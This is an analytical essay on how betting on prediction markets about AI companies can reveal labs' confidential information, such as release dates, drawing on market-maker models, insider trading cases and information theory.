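# Prediction Markets as Leak Channels for Confidential AI Lab Information

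## Prediction markets on AI companies and what the companies keep secret

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts about future events. These are usually event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, normally $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. According to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*, most of the events once came from politics and economic data, but a growing share now comes from corporate affairs. AI companies are a popular subject. People bet on when OpenAI, Google or Anthropic will release a model, whose model will rank first on a public leaderboard, who will run a company and when it will go public. Some potential bettors already know the answer because they work on the model or are negotiating the deal.

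Suppose a contract on the release of a new model by the end of the month rises from 40 to 75 cents overnight, with no announcement, press report or public trace of the model to explain it. Someone who knows the date may have bought, revealing the secret through the price. A rumour may also have spread through a group chat, or one enthusiast may have placed a large order while few others were trading. Judging whether such markets expose what AI companies keep secret, including facts about the safety and capabilities of their systems, requires first understanding what the contracts are and what an outsider can see of them.

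### How a release contract works

In 2025 Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, listed a set of contracts on Google's Gemini 3.0 model. Accrue's *Gemini 3.0 released by...?*, a copy of the market's data, preserves the rules. A YES share pays if Google makes Gemini 3.0 available to the general public by the stated date. An open beta or a waitlist that anyone can join counts, but a closed beta or other private access does not. Google must also have announced the release as open to the public. A product labelled Gemini 2.5 would not qualify, but one with an unexpected name would if it were recognisably the successor to Gemini 2.0. The main evidence is official information from Google, with credible press reports as a check.

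A contract's resolution is the decision on whether the event happened, after which the winners collect. 27research's *Understanding how Polymarket works* (2025) explains that Polymarket leaves this decision to an outside system called UMA. The outcome can depend on the contract's exact wording. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a contract on whether Polymarket's own American exchange would go "live" before the end of the year. The company quietly opened the exchange to a small group of testers, traders disagreed about whether that was enough, and the question went to a vote on a blockchain. The Gemini rules settle this point in advance by excluding closed betas.

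Traders set the prices on Polymarket through what its documentation describes as an order book, a list of all open offers to buy and sell. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest any seller accepts is the ask, and the site displays the midpoint. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, the page shows 37, although a person who wants a share at once pays 40. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the page shows the price of the last trade instead. The displayed price can move without a trade. For example, if the seller at 40 cents withdraws and the next one wants 44, the page goes from 37 to 39. A large buy order uses up the cheapest offers and then moves on to more expensive ones. The market's depth is the amount of money it takes to move the price by a given amount.

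People read the price of a share as the probability that the event will happen. A trader who pays 43 cents for a YES share gains 57 cents if the model ships in time and loses 43 if it does not, so the purchase makes money on average only if the chance is above 43%. Traders who think the chance is higher buy and those who think it is lower sell, so the price ends up somewhere between their opinions. The price is only an approximate probability, because fees and the wait for the payout also affect what a share is worth to a buyer. To someone who knows that the launch is next Tuesday, the share is worth nearly a dollar.

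A deadline contract is a contract on whether something will happen by a given date. Exchanges often list several on the same event with successive dates, and such a date ladder gives more information than any single contract. Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, a copy of Polymarket's prices apparently from mid-August 2026, lists contracts on the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 at 11 cents for 31 August, 43 for 30 September and 84 for 31 December. Subtracting successive prices gives a probability distribution: 11% for a release by the end of August, 32% for September, 41% for the last three months of the year, and 16% for later or never.

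Price changes along the ladder are informative too. Over the preceding day, the September contract had fallen by 13.5 cents and the December contract by only 1.5, so about 12 points of probability had moved from September into the last quarter. If the prices were reliable, traders had come to expect a delay but were still about as sure as before of a release within the year. Trading was thin, though, with only about $7,800 changing hands that day on the September contract and less than $300 on the December one, so the December price may have been out of date.

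### How much money the contracts attract

The Gemini 3.0 contracts were far busier. Trading on the eight deadline contracts came to $16.4 million. The trade explorer Struct records about $6 million from 3,568 traders on one of them. Polymarket also offered a version with a separate contract for each day. Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released?* puts its volume at $13.5 million, including $9.3 million on the contract for 18 November 2025, the day Google released the model. All the GPT-6 release contracts together had drawn $288,150 by May 2026, according to PolymarketScan's *GPT-6 released by…?*. Volume counts every trade, so a share that changes hands five times counts five times, and the money at risk at any moment is smaller than these totals suggest.

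The Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* put trading in all AI contracts at around $20 million for August 2025. Late that year The Information reported bets of nearly $10 million in one week on the latest OpenAI model. By 14 August 2026, traders on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, had put more than $8.7 million through a contract on which company will have the best AI at the end of the year, with Anthropic's Claude at 66%, according to the Brazilian outlet Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stock market listing then drew larger sums. By 28 October 2026 the Polymarket contract on its timing had reached $6 million, and CNA put the total for all contracts on the listing, across both exchanges, at tens of millions. In November traders bet more than $14 million in four days on who would run the chipmaker Nvidia, according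 to *TIME*, as cited in Common Dreams' *Watchdog Demands Probe of Suspiciously Timed Bets on Huang's Reinstatement*.

### What outsiders can see

Polymarket matches orders on its own servers and then settles each trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can look up what a wallet, a pseudonymous blockchain account, has bought and sold. Struct shows that a trader under the name MotherTheresa has been active since February 2023 and has made 60,388 purchases, with a total volume of $36.2 million, but it does not show the trader's legal name. In the Nvidia affair, journalists could see that soon after 2 a.m. an account with no username had begun betting on the return of the chief executive, Jensen Huang, buying shares at 3 cents. Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses blockchains, identified two clusters of accounts that had bet only on Nvidia and had started within minutes of receiving funds.

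Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, collects its traders' identities but does not publish them. It requires a name, birth date, telephone number and address before anyone can trade, and may ask for a passport or driver's licence. Since 2026 it has also collected the name of the trader's employer for markets in which it sees a high risk of insider trading. The public can see the order book and, according to Kalshi's *Reporting Requirements and Transparency*, daily figures and a real-time report of each transaction. The data service Codex warns its customers that Kalshi's feed contains no information about individual traders.

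Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, maintains that insiders on his exchange are "committing crime in broad daylight". The Block's *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026) reports his example, a bet by the former congressman George Santos on his own attendance at the State of the Union address. Mansour said a hundred users complained about the bet within minutes. Users can evidently notice an odd trade, but they can't use Kalshi's public feed to check whether the same person was also right about the last three model releases. On Polymarket, they can check by looking up the person's wallet.

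Unlike Kalshi and Polymarket, Manifold uses play money and lets its users write the questions. An insider has little to gain there, but the questions can cover topics that no real-money exchange lists. When The Information compared the sites, Kalshi and Polymarket had contracts on whether OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (a system as smart as a person) within the next year, while Manifold's users were betting on what year such a system would arise and which company would build it.

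### What the companies keep confidential

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, keep several kinds of information secret, and who knows it varies a good deal by kind. The table shows the typical pattern.

| Secret | Who knows inside the lab | Who knows outside |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Product, engineering, legal and press staff | Cloud partners, early customers, journalists who have agreed to hold the story |
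| Test results on capability and safety | Evaluation and research teams, executives | Outside evaluators, government testing institutes |
| Training methods | A small group of researchers and engineers | Few people apart from former staff |
| Safety incidents | Security and safety staff, lawyers, executives | Affected companies, outside investigators, sometimes regulators |
| Pauses in training or release | The teams whose work stops, executives | Partners waiting for the model, perhaps suppliers of computing power |
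| Departures | The person leaving, close colleagues, the board | The next employer, recruiters, friends |
| Deals and share listings | Executives, finance and legal staff | The other party, banks, law firms, investors |

Release dates are probably the hardest of these to keep secret. Google has to add a new Gemini model to many of its products before launch, and Rishab Jain, a Harvard undergraduate who spoke to the Hindustan Times, looks for the resulting changes in the source files of Google's apps and in public code repositories. He had won $3,500 in about two months. Deals involve fewer people, but many of them work for other companies. For example, Kalshi lists a contract on which bank will lead Anthropic's share offering, and the banks will probably know before the public does. Kalshi names product releases among the markets that touch on inside information, and it rates the risk higher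 where the outcome depends on a decision by one person or an opaque group, as a model's launch date does.

### What counts as a leak

A prediction market leaks confidential information when it lets outsiders infer that information from its prices, its visible trades, its existence, or the way it is handled. This definition does not depend on whether the insider makes money, although press coverage tends to treat leaking and profiting as the same thing.

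An insider can profit without leaking information through the market price. An employee who buys 1,000 YES shares at 40 cents from a single large seller spends $400 and collects $1,000 after the launch. If the seller has more shares on offer at the same price, the displayed price may not move, and in a market with $6 million in volume, nobody has much reason to look at one such purchase.

A trade can also leak a company's plan even if the trader loses the bet. An engineer who knows that a launch is planned for 28 June might buy heavily into "released by June 30" and drive the price from 40 cents to 75, and competitors could then guess the plan. If a late test goes badly on 27 June and the company holds the model back, the engineer loses the whole stake. Under rules like those for Gemini 3.0, the engineer would lose even if the model came out on schedule, if the company released it only to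 selected customers.

Outsiders can learn from individual bets on Polymarket even when the price doesn't move. Gizmodo reports that after a social media account drew attention to a suspected insider's bet on the launch of OpenAI's web browser, the account's followers copied the bet and made money.

Plenty of informed trading involves no confidential information. Jain's does not, since anyone could read the same files. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the contract on a release of GPT-5.5 by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% in a week, after traces of the model turned up in OpenAI's programming tool (also called Codex, but unconnected with the data service). In that case, traders were reacting to a leak from the tool. Ordinary news also moves prices. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that when the Pentagon declared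 Anthropic a "supply chain risk", traders' estimate of the chance that the company would have a valuation above $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%.

National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, treats trading event contracts on confidential information as insider trading when it breaches a duty to the information's source. OpenAI dismissed an employee over such bets for a similar reason, the misuse of company information for personal gain. If a lab allowed its staff to bet, they would no longer be breaching a duty, but outsiders would learn just as much from the trades.

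Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has presented the disclosure of information as a merit of his platform. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him telling Axios in 2025 that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". He probably said this in the 18 November interview covered by Axios' *Polymarket CEO blasts sportsbooks as "scam"* (2025). In a longer version of the remark, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Designated Felon*, he adds that the market then changes. The company has since promised to monitor for misconduct, but a *New York Times* article excerpted in Berkman Klein Center's *Dozens of Polymarket Bets Show Signs of Insider Trading, The Times Finds* (2026) calls its public statements "sometimes contradictory".

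Coplan is right that the exchange gives insiders a financial incentive, but he too readily assumes that they will divulge what they know. An insider profits by holding the right shares at resolution, or by selling them at a higher price before then. While the insider is still buying, each one-cent rise in the price cuts the profit on the next share by a cent, so the insider has a reason to buy quietly and tell nobody.

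## How an insider's bet puts a secret into a public price

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab knows that the company plans to release its next model on June 28. Launch dates can slip, so the engineer puts the probability of a release by June 30, q, at 50%. A public contract that pays $1 if the model is released by then costs 10 cents, so the market's probability, p, is 10%. The engineer's expected gain on the first share is q − p, or 40 cents. Buying shares pushes p up towards q. Outsiders see only the resulting price, and how close it comes to q depends on who sells the shares and on what terms.

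### A bet against an automated market maker

The easiest seller to analyse is a program that always quotes a price. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes the best-known formula for one, the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program counts the YES shares (y) and NO shares (n) it has sold and sets the price of YES at e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). The number b fixes the depth: the larger it is, the more shares it takes to move the price. For each purchase the program charges the resulting increase in b·ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), a quantity that *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, calls the cost function. If a trader buys only YES shares, n stays the same, and the charge for raising the price from p0 to p1 simplifies to

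b · ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p1)).

The trader's profit if the event happens is b·ln(p1/p0).

With b = 1,000, the engineer pays about $588 to move the price from 10% to 50% and receives about 2,197 shares, at an average of 27 cents each. If the model ships in time, the shares pay $2,197, for a profit of about $1,609; otherwise, the engineer loses the $588. At even odds, the engineer gains $511 on average. Stopping at 50% maximizes this average gain, since every share beyond 50 cents costs more than the engineer thinks it is worth. The price therefore stops exactly at q, and anyone who knows that an insider was trading can read the engineer's private estimate from it.

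*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) shows that this holds only if the trader cares about average profit, not risk, and considers only the current round. Real insiders have limited savings and something to lose. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure of the release. The table divides the purchase that would move the price to 90% into three stages.

| Price move | Cost | Shares bought | Average gain at a 90% chance |
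|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | $118 | 811 | $612 |
| 20% to 50% | $470 | 1,386 | $778 |
| 50% to 90% | $1,609 | 2,197 | $368 |

The last stretch takes nearly three quarters of the money but yields about a fifth of the gain. An engineer with $600 to spare will stop buying at 50 cents, so outsiders will see an even chance when the engineer is nearly certain. A price that an insider has moved therefore tends to understate the insider's confidence.

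Other traders then have to decide what the jump means. A trader who still thinks the probability is 10% could buy NO shares until the price returns to 10 cents, but would have to spend $1,609 to make a profit of only $588 if the model isn't released. Few will do this if they suspect the buyer knew something. If someone does, the engineer can buy again at 10 cents.

Even traders with no opinion about the model can spread the jump to other contracts on the same date ladder. If "released by July 31" still costs 45 cents when the June contract reaches 50, a trader can buy YES on July for 45 cents and NO on June for 50. At least one must pay a dollar, whatever the release date, so the pair earns 5 cents or more without risk. Traders who look for such gaps will push the July price up too.

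### The same bet in an order book

The scoring-rule program needs funding because it loses money to well-informed traders, though Hanson shows that its loss has a fixed limit. Polymarket and Kalshi use order books instead. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, attribute this to control over losses, since a person who posts offers can choose prices that leave a profit, while the program must trade at whatever price its formula gives.

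Say the highest bid for the June contract is 9 cents, and sellers offer 400 shares at 11 cents, 500 at 15, 600 at 25 and 700 at 40, with the next offer at 52. The engineer buys all 2,200 for $549, close to the cost under the scoring rule. The gap between bid and ask is now 43 cents, so Polymarket's page shows the last trade, and the displayed price has gone from 10 to 40 cents. The leak lasts if other buyers raise their bids to 35 cents, but if a new seller soon offers shares at 13, the displayed price falls to 11 and the secret will have been visible only briefly.

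An engineer can avoid the price jump by posting a bid at 10 cents and waiting for sellers. At 200 shares a day, the whole purchase takes eleven days, and the displayed price may hardly move. But the release date may arrive first, or someone else may learn the date and buy the cheap shares.

An insider who knows of a delay would buy NO shares instead. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) explains that on Polymarket one YES and one NO share together can always be exchanged for a dollar, so buying NO has the same effect as selling YES. An observer can't reliably tell from the order book alone who is pushing the price in which direction. When Dubach used the public order feed to infer whether the active party in each trade was buying or selling, the inference matched the blockchain record only about 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

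When a contract has many possible winners, such as the one on which company has the best AI, an insider's purchase can raise one company's price for a while without showing which rival the insider expects to lose. A scoring rule automatically lowers the prices of all the other companies when somebody buys YES shares on Google. On the exchanges, each company has a separate order book, so its rivals' prices stay the same until somebody trades or changes an offer. Zang and colleagues reconstructed the books of 16,036 Polymarket events with up to ten outcomes and found that the total price of a YES share on every outcome tends to rise with the number of outcomes, mostly because sellers' margins add up.

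### Why an insider buys slowly

The economist Albert Kyle's classic paper *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) models the engineer's choice between one large order and many small ones. The model has three kinds of participants: one insider who knows what an asset will turn out to be worth, uninformed "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and market makers who set the price. The market makers see only the total of everyone's orders. When that total is large, they cannot tell whether the insider or the noise traders are buying, so the insider can hide orders among those of the noise traders.

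In the simplest version there is a single round of trading. The asset's value is normally distributed around the opening price p0 with variance Σ0, and the noise traders' net order has standard deviation σu. The market makers raise the price in proportion to the total order:

price = p0 + λ · (insider's order + noise traders' order), with λ = ½ · √Σ0 / σu.

Lambda (λ) is the price impact, the amount by which one extra share moves the price. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the depth. Each share the insider buys raises the price of the whole order, so the insider stops buying when the next share would add more to the total cost than it would bring in. This earns ½ · σu · √Σ0 on average, so doubling the noise trading doubles the profit.

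After the round, the variance of the asset's value given the price is Σ0/2, so half of the private information, measured as variance, has entered the price. The price's typical error, measured as standard deviation, has fallen by only about 29%. With many rounds, the insider spreads the purchase out and the information enters gradually. In the limit of continuous trading, it enters at a constant rate, and the price contains all of it by the end of trading.

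A share in a release contract pays either nothing or a dollar, and a normal distribution describes that payoff badly. *Strategic Trading with Binary Payoffs* (2026), an unsigned working paper, solves the trading model for such contracts. Its results deserve some caution, but the one-round case is easy to follow. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and the noise traders' net order is typically around 1,000 shares in either direction. An insider who knows that the AI model will ship buys 1,000 shares. If the noise traders' orders cancel out, the price rises to 88 cents, but if they sell 1,000 on net, it stays at 50 and nothing leaks. On average the insider pays 78 cents a share and earns $219. The same order moves the price most near 50 cents and hardly at all near 0 or 100, where the market makers are already confident.

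The paper also finds that a lone insider trades more heavily as resolution approaches, while several insiders who know the same thing trade early because each wants to buy before the others push the price up. If that is right, the number of people who share a secret affects when it leaks as well as whether it does. A launch date known to a whole product team and its partners should affect the price sooner than a decision known to one executive.

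By contrast, fear of punishment can lead insiders to trade in ways that would leave part of a lab's secret out of the price until the announcement. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (2026) reports a finding by Çetin (2025) that an insider who faces legal risk does better to stop trading before the price reaches the true value. It also describes "stealth trading", in which insiders use medium-sized orders to blend in with the trades around them.

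Kyle's formula assumes that market makers know an insider is always present. A contract on an AI model's release may have no insider, and market makers who think insiders are rare will respond less to a large order than the formula implies. Lambda has also proved difficult to measure on real exchanges. Dubach cites work by Tsang and Yang showing that it fell roughly tenfold as the market on the 2024 American election matured, which fits the idea that orders move prices less in busy markets. But the estimates in *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) are mostly negative, which would mean that buying lowers the price. The paper tentatively attributes this to the way trading behaves as contracts near resolution. Kyle's formula can indicate the direction of these effects, but it is not reliable enough to compute how far $10,000 would move a particular AI contract.

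### How market makers defend themselves

Kyle's market makers respond to the total of all orders, while Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, look at trades that arrive one at a time. A market maker who offers shares at 50 cents loses money when insiders buy shares that are worth more. To cover these losses, the market maker has to charge everyone else a little extra, which creates a gap between the bid and the ask even if running the business costs nothing.

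Suppose one trader in five is an insider who knows whether the model will ship, and the other four are as likely to buy as to sell. Then 60% of incoming orders are purchases if the model will ship, and 40% are if it won't. A purchase therefore raises the market maker's estimate of the chance of a release from 50% to 60%, so the market maker asks 60 cents for a share and, by the same reasoning, bids 40 cents. After one purchase, the bid rises to 50 cents and the ask to 69 cents. After five purchases in a row, the estimate reaches 88% even though each buyer took only one share, so a run of small orders in the same direction can leak as much as a large one.

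If half of the traders were insiders, the first quotes would be 25 and 75 cents, and many uninformed people would not trade at those prices. Insiders would then make up a larger share of the remaining traders, which would widen the gap between the quotes further. Glosten and Milgrom show that the market can shut down completely. Insiders then cannot reveal what they know by trading, and the market stays shut until they leave or the news comes out elsewhere. A contract that everyone believes is full of lab employees could therefore leak nothing. The essay *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem* describes the same danger for the exchanges. Insider trading makes their prices useful, but insiders profit from ordinary users' losses, and those users leave if they come to think the market is rigged.

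The gaps on Polymarket are wide compared with those on the stock market. Across 600 markets, most of them on cryptocurrencies, Dubach found that a trader typically pays 13% to 18% above the midpoint for a share that costs less than 10 cents, and 2% to 4% above it for a share near 50 cents. For heavily traded American stocks, the figure is below 0.1%. The gaps on Polymarket partly reflect small budgets and long waits for a payout, as well as fear of insiders.

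Zang and colleagues argue that competition drives market makers to place their offers outside the range that any news would reach. In their model, informed traders find nothing worth buying in the order book and trade with an automated market maker if there is one. Their evidence comes partly from 738,393 trades in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, where the regular market makers earned 91% of their profit at settlement and little from earlier trading. But those contracts give an insider almost no time to act, while a contract on an AI release may run for months with old offers still on the book. Placing offers this way also can't shut out every insider, since some have found sellers. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, recounts that six new wallets bought YES at prices as low as 10 cents in the hours before the American and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026 and made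 about $1.2 million.

### Why the price stops short of the secret

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why prices cannot contain everything that informed people know. Gathering information costs money. If the price immediately revealed all of it, anyone could learn it for free by looking at the price, and nobody would pay to gather it. But then the price would contain no information, and someone could profit by gathering some. The only stable outcome is a price that reveals part of the information and leaves those who gathered it enough profit to cover their costs.

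In their main example the price depends on the private information and on random changes in supply. The share of the variation in the price that comes from the information, the squared correlation between the two, is

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where c is the cost of the information, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the ratio of what the information predicts to what remains unpredictable. With n = 1 and a·c = 0.1, the result is 78%. Doubling the cost lowers it to 51%. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula at all: more noise makes it more profitable to be informed, more people become informed, and the two effects cancel out.

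Rishab Jain spends hours reading through app code for signs of the next Gemini model. The engineer learns the launch date without that work but risks dismissal and prosecution by betting on it, so in the engineer's case c is that risk. On this view, a lab that catches more of its betting employees also makes the price less informative, because the remaining profit has to reward a greater risk.

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of Polymarket's complete history, which covers 1.72 million accounts. About 3% of those accounts caused most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. The study identified only 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information, so most of the people who make these prices accurate probably have no inside information.

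### Thin and deep contracts on AI

AI contracts range from thinly traded ones, such as those on GPT-6, to much busier ones, such as those on Gemini 3.0. Under the scoring rule, the same $588 bet moves the price much more in a thin market than in a deep one. Each row starts from a price of 10 cents.

| Depth (b) | Price after spending $588 | Profit if the model ships |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.7 cents | $230 |
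| 1,000 | 50 cents | $1,609 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 cents | $5,140 |

In the thin market, the purchase is obvious and the profit is smaller than the amount spent. In the deep market, the profit is more than twenty times as large and the price barely moves. A clear-thinking insider will therefore avoid the thin contract, since $230 isn't worth risking a career, but someone who misjudges the risk or isn't trading for money might still buy it. An employee who wanted the public to know about a delay could cheaply move a thin market, though other traders, knowing this, would have little reason to trust the new price.

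A deep market can leak as much as a thin one. In Kyle's model, a risk-neutral insider in a market with twice the noise trading buys twice as much, and the price reveals exactly the same amount of information. Grossman and Stiglitz reach a similar result in a different way. Both results depend on insiders having enough money and willingness to take risks to scale up their bets, and Kyle notes that his no longer holds if the insider is risk-averse. An engineer with a few thousand dollars would barely move the price of a deep contract, but a well-funded insider, or fifty colleagues with the same idea, could move it a lot. Deep contracts also attract more insiders, so most leaks through prices may well happen there.

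The known cases are too few to settle this. Nechepurenko's inventory lists eight publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading on Polymarket. They are not concentrated in the largest markets, and the smallest market involved had only $148,000 in volume. But the inventory leaves out any cases that nobody noticed, and an insider's bet is easiest to overlook in a big market.

### How copy traders amplify a visible bet

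A bet can also leak through Polymarket's public trading records. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses 588 million trades reconstructed from these records. Some traders search the records for wallets that have traded well in the past and buy whatever those wallets buy.

Traders who copy an insider can turn a modest purchase into a large price move. With b = 1,000, suppose the engineer spends $118 on 811 shares and moves the price from 10 to 20 cents. One follower buys the same number for $223, which moves the price to 36 cents, and a second buys the same number for about $371, which moves it to 56 cents. The engineer, the only one of the three with inside information, supplied less than a fifth of the money. To outsiders who see only the price, three people seem to have reached the same view.

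The followers get a worse price than the engineer because they buy after the price has moved. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) calls this the "imitation penalty" and finds it even for copiers who react immediately. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tested copying on Polymarket in October 2026. In simulated trading, the copier paid more than the original wallet in 201 of 283 cases, by about one cent a share on average. The simulation made $44, while a shorter trial with real money lost $3. These sums are tiny and the trial lasted less than two weeks, but a cent a share is a serious cost for anyone who copies many trades.

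Followers can also reduce the insider's profit. *A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders* (2026) adds traders who chase price movements to Kyle's model, and finds that the price reveals the insider's information faster and the insider earns less. An insider who plans to hold the shares until resolution therefore has good reason to use a new wallet for each bet, or several wallets at once. One who wants to sell before the announcement may welcome followers, because they will buy the shares. A trader with a well-known wallet could do the same with no inside information.

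### What a market gives away without a trade

A market can also leak confidential information through its existence, its wording, the comments below it, or its removal, even if nobody bets. Suppose a Manifold user asks "Will the lab release Larkspur before September?" when no outsider has heard of a model by that name. The question itself reveals the code name. Detailed rules can also reveal secrets. If a contract asks whether a company will "resume" training and its author is well informed, the wording reveals that the company has stopped.

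Comments are a more direct channel than trades. A person who bought cheap shares and wants to sell them soon has a motive to explain publicly why the price should be higher, and the explanation may reveal more than the trade did. Even a warning to other users that "people on the team are betting here" reveals something about who has inside information.

The way an exchange handles a market is harder to interpret. If Polymarket took down a contract on a safety incident the day after a lab complained, people would suspect that there had been an incident. But exchanges also remove markets because the rules are ambiguous, the subject is in bad taste or their lawyers are worried, so the removal alone proves little. Kalshi's request for an employer's name on certain markets shows that the exchange thinks insiders could profit there, but that was already easy to guess.

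All of this depends on the author or commenter really knowing something. Thousands of people write questions and comments about AI companies, and most of them are guessing. Unlike bettors, they lose no money when they guess wrong.

### When nothing leaks

Most secrets never reach a market, because the people who know them don't bet. An insider's trade also won't reveal a secret if it is too small to notice. Even a larger order can be hidden if uninformed traders happen to sell at the same moment, as in the case where the insider bought 1,000 shares while others sold 1,000.

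The timing of a bet matters as much as its size. An insider who buys ten minutes before the announcement may push the price from 10 cents to 90 and take a large profit from the sellers, but outsiders learn the secret only ten minutes early, which is too late for a rival lab to change its plans. The lab has lost almost no secrecy, even though the exchange has a case of insider trading to investigate.

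A leak can also be public and go unnoticed. American prosecutors charged a special forces soldier with using classified information to bet on Polymarket before the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The record of his trades was public the whole time, but according to *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*, the Venezuelans apparently did not notice, and he made $400,000.

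## Which secrets a contract can carry

An insider's bet can reveal a secret only if some contract's payout depends on it, and exchanges pay out on events that the public can check. An engineer who knows that a model failed a safety test cannot bet on the failure if nobody will ever publish the result, because no exchange could determine who had won.

This public-resolution limit also means that insiders bet on disclosure rather than exactly on the event itself. Suppose a contract that pays if a lab pauses training before the end of the year costs 10 cents. An employee knows that the lab has already paused, but also that its executives plan to say nothing until spring. If the employee thinks there is a 4% chance of the news getting out by December, they can expect to profit by buying NO. The price then falls, and outsiders conclude that a pause has become less likely, although one has already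 begun.

A trader can avoid waiting for the payout by selling once rumours have pushed the price up, but by then the secret is already getting out another way.

### How much information a price can hold

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a contract's price implies a probability p, learning the outcome conveys on average

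H(p) = −p · log2(p) − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when the price is 50 cents, and about 0.47 bits when it is 10 cents. At 10 cents, a YES conveys 3.3 bits because it is a surprise, but a NO, which is nine times as likely, conveys only 0.15.

An insider who is unsure of the outcome moves the price only part of the way to 0 or 100 cents. A move from p to q conveys q·log2(q/p) + (1 − q)·log2((1 − q)/(1 − p)) bits, or 0.74 bits for the engineer who raised the price from 10 to 50 cents. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, an insider's average gain is proportional to the number of bits conveyed. With b = 1,000, the program pays about $693 per bit, so the engineer gains $511 on average.

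A date ladder can convey more than one bit, since it has more than two possible answers. In the made-up ladder below, traders first expect a release around week 4. Then insiders trade on their knowledge that the company has moved the launch to week 5.

| Release in | Deadline price before | Chance before | Deadline price after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 5 cents | 5% | 1 cent | 1% |
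| Week 2 | 15 cents | 10% | 2 cents | 1% |
| Week 3 | 35 cents | 20% | 5 cents | 3% |
| Week 4 | 60 cents | 25% | 12 cents | 7% |
| Week 5 | 75 cents | 15% | 82 cents | 70% |
| Week 6 | 85 cents | 10% | 90 cents | 8% |
| Later or never | no contract | 15% | no contract | 10% |

Adding up −p·log2(p) over the rows gives 2.67 bits of uncertainty before the trades and 1.54 after, so the ladder removed about 1.1 bits. If the exchange had listed only the week 4 contract, outsiders would have seen its price fall from 60 to 12 cents and learned that the launch had slipped, but not to which week. Finer ladders can convey more information. Polymarket's separate contracts for each day on Gemini 3.0 could have conveyed up to 4.9 bits if every day of a 30-day month had been equally likely.

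These amounts are tiny compared with a lab's technical secrets. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A ten-page description of a training method needs perhaps 30,000 bits even after ideal compression. A jump in the price of a benchmark contract might suggest that a lab has found a better method, but a rival would still have to work out what the method is. Encoding a file in the sizes of trades on a public blockchain is possible in theory but harder than emailing it.

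The number of bits does not measure what the information is worth. A competitor can learn from less than three bits that a launch is a week away, and bring its own launch forward.

### What the contracts on AI companies can expose

The main kinds of contract offered in 2025 and 2026 differ in how closely their outcomes follow an internal fact.

| Contract on | What an insider may know | What the price can expose |
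|---|---|---|
| Release by a date | The launch plan | The week or day of the launch, but not the reason for a change |
| Top place on a leaderboard | Comparisons with rival models, the launch plan | That a strong model is coming before the deadline |
| A benchmark score | The result of an in-house test | A range for the score, if there are contracts on several thresholds |
| An executive's departure | A resignation or dismissal that has been agreed | Whether the person is leaving, and by when |
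| A stock market listing | The date, the banks, the planned share price | The date and the banks exactly, the market value roughly |
| An announcement of AGI | The text of a planned statement | What the company will say, but little about the model |

A bet that a company will rank first pays out only if its model is good enough, released in time and not overtaken by a rival. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but Google had the top model at the end of the month. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists a trader who bought 1,342 YES shares at an average of 52 cents and ended up with nothing for them. An insider who knew only the launch date could have lost the same bet.

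Comparing two contracts can separate traders' expectations about a model's quality from their expectations about its timing. Suppose a lab can take first place only with its next model. "Released by June 30" costs 50 cents and "top of the leaderboard on June 30" costs 20, so traders give the model a 20/50 = 40% chance of coming first if it ships by then. If the leaderboard contract rises to 35 cents and the release contract stays at 50, that chance rises to 35/50 = 70%, possibly because somebody has seen the lab's internal comparisons.

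Benchmark contracts are more direct, since labs usually run well-known tests before a launch and the staff involved know the score. Prices for contracts on scores above 40%, 50% and 60% give a probability distribution over results, just as a date ladder does over dates. The in-house score may still differ from the one that decides the contract, because an outside tester may use different settings or allow the model less computing time.

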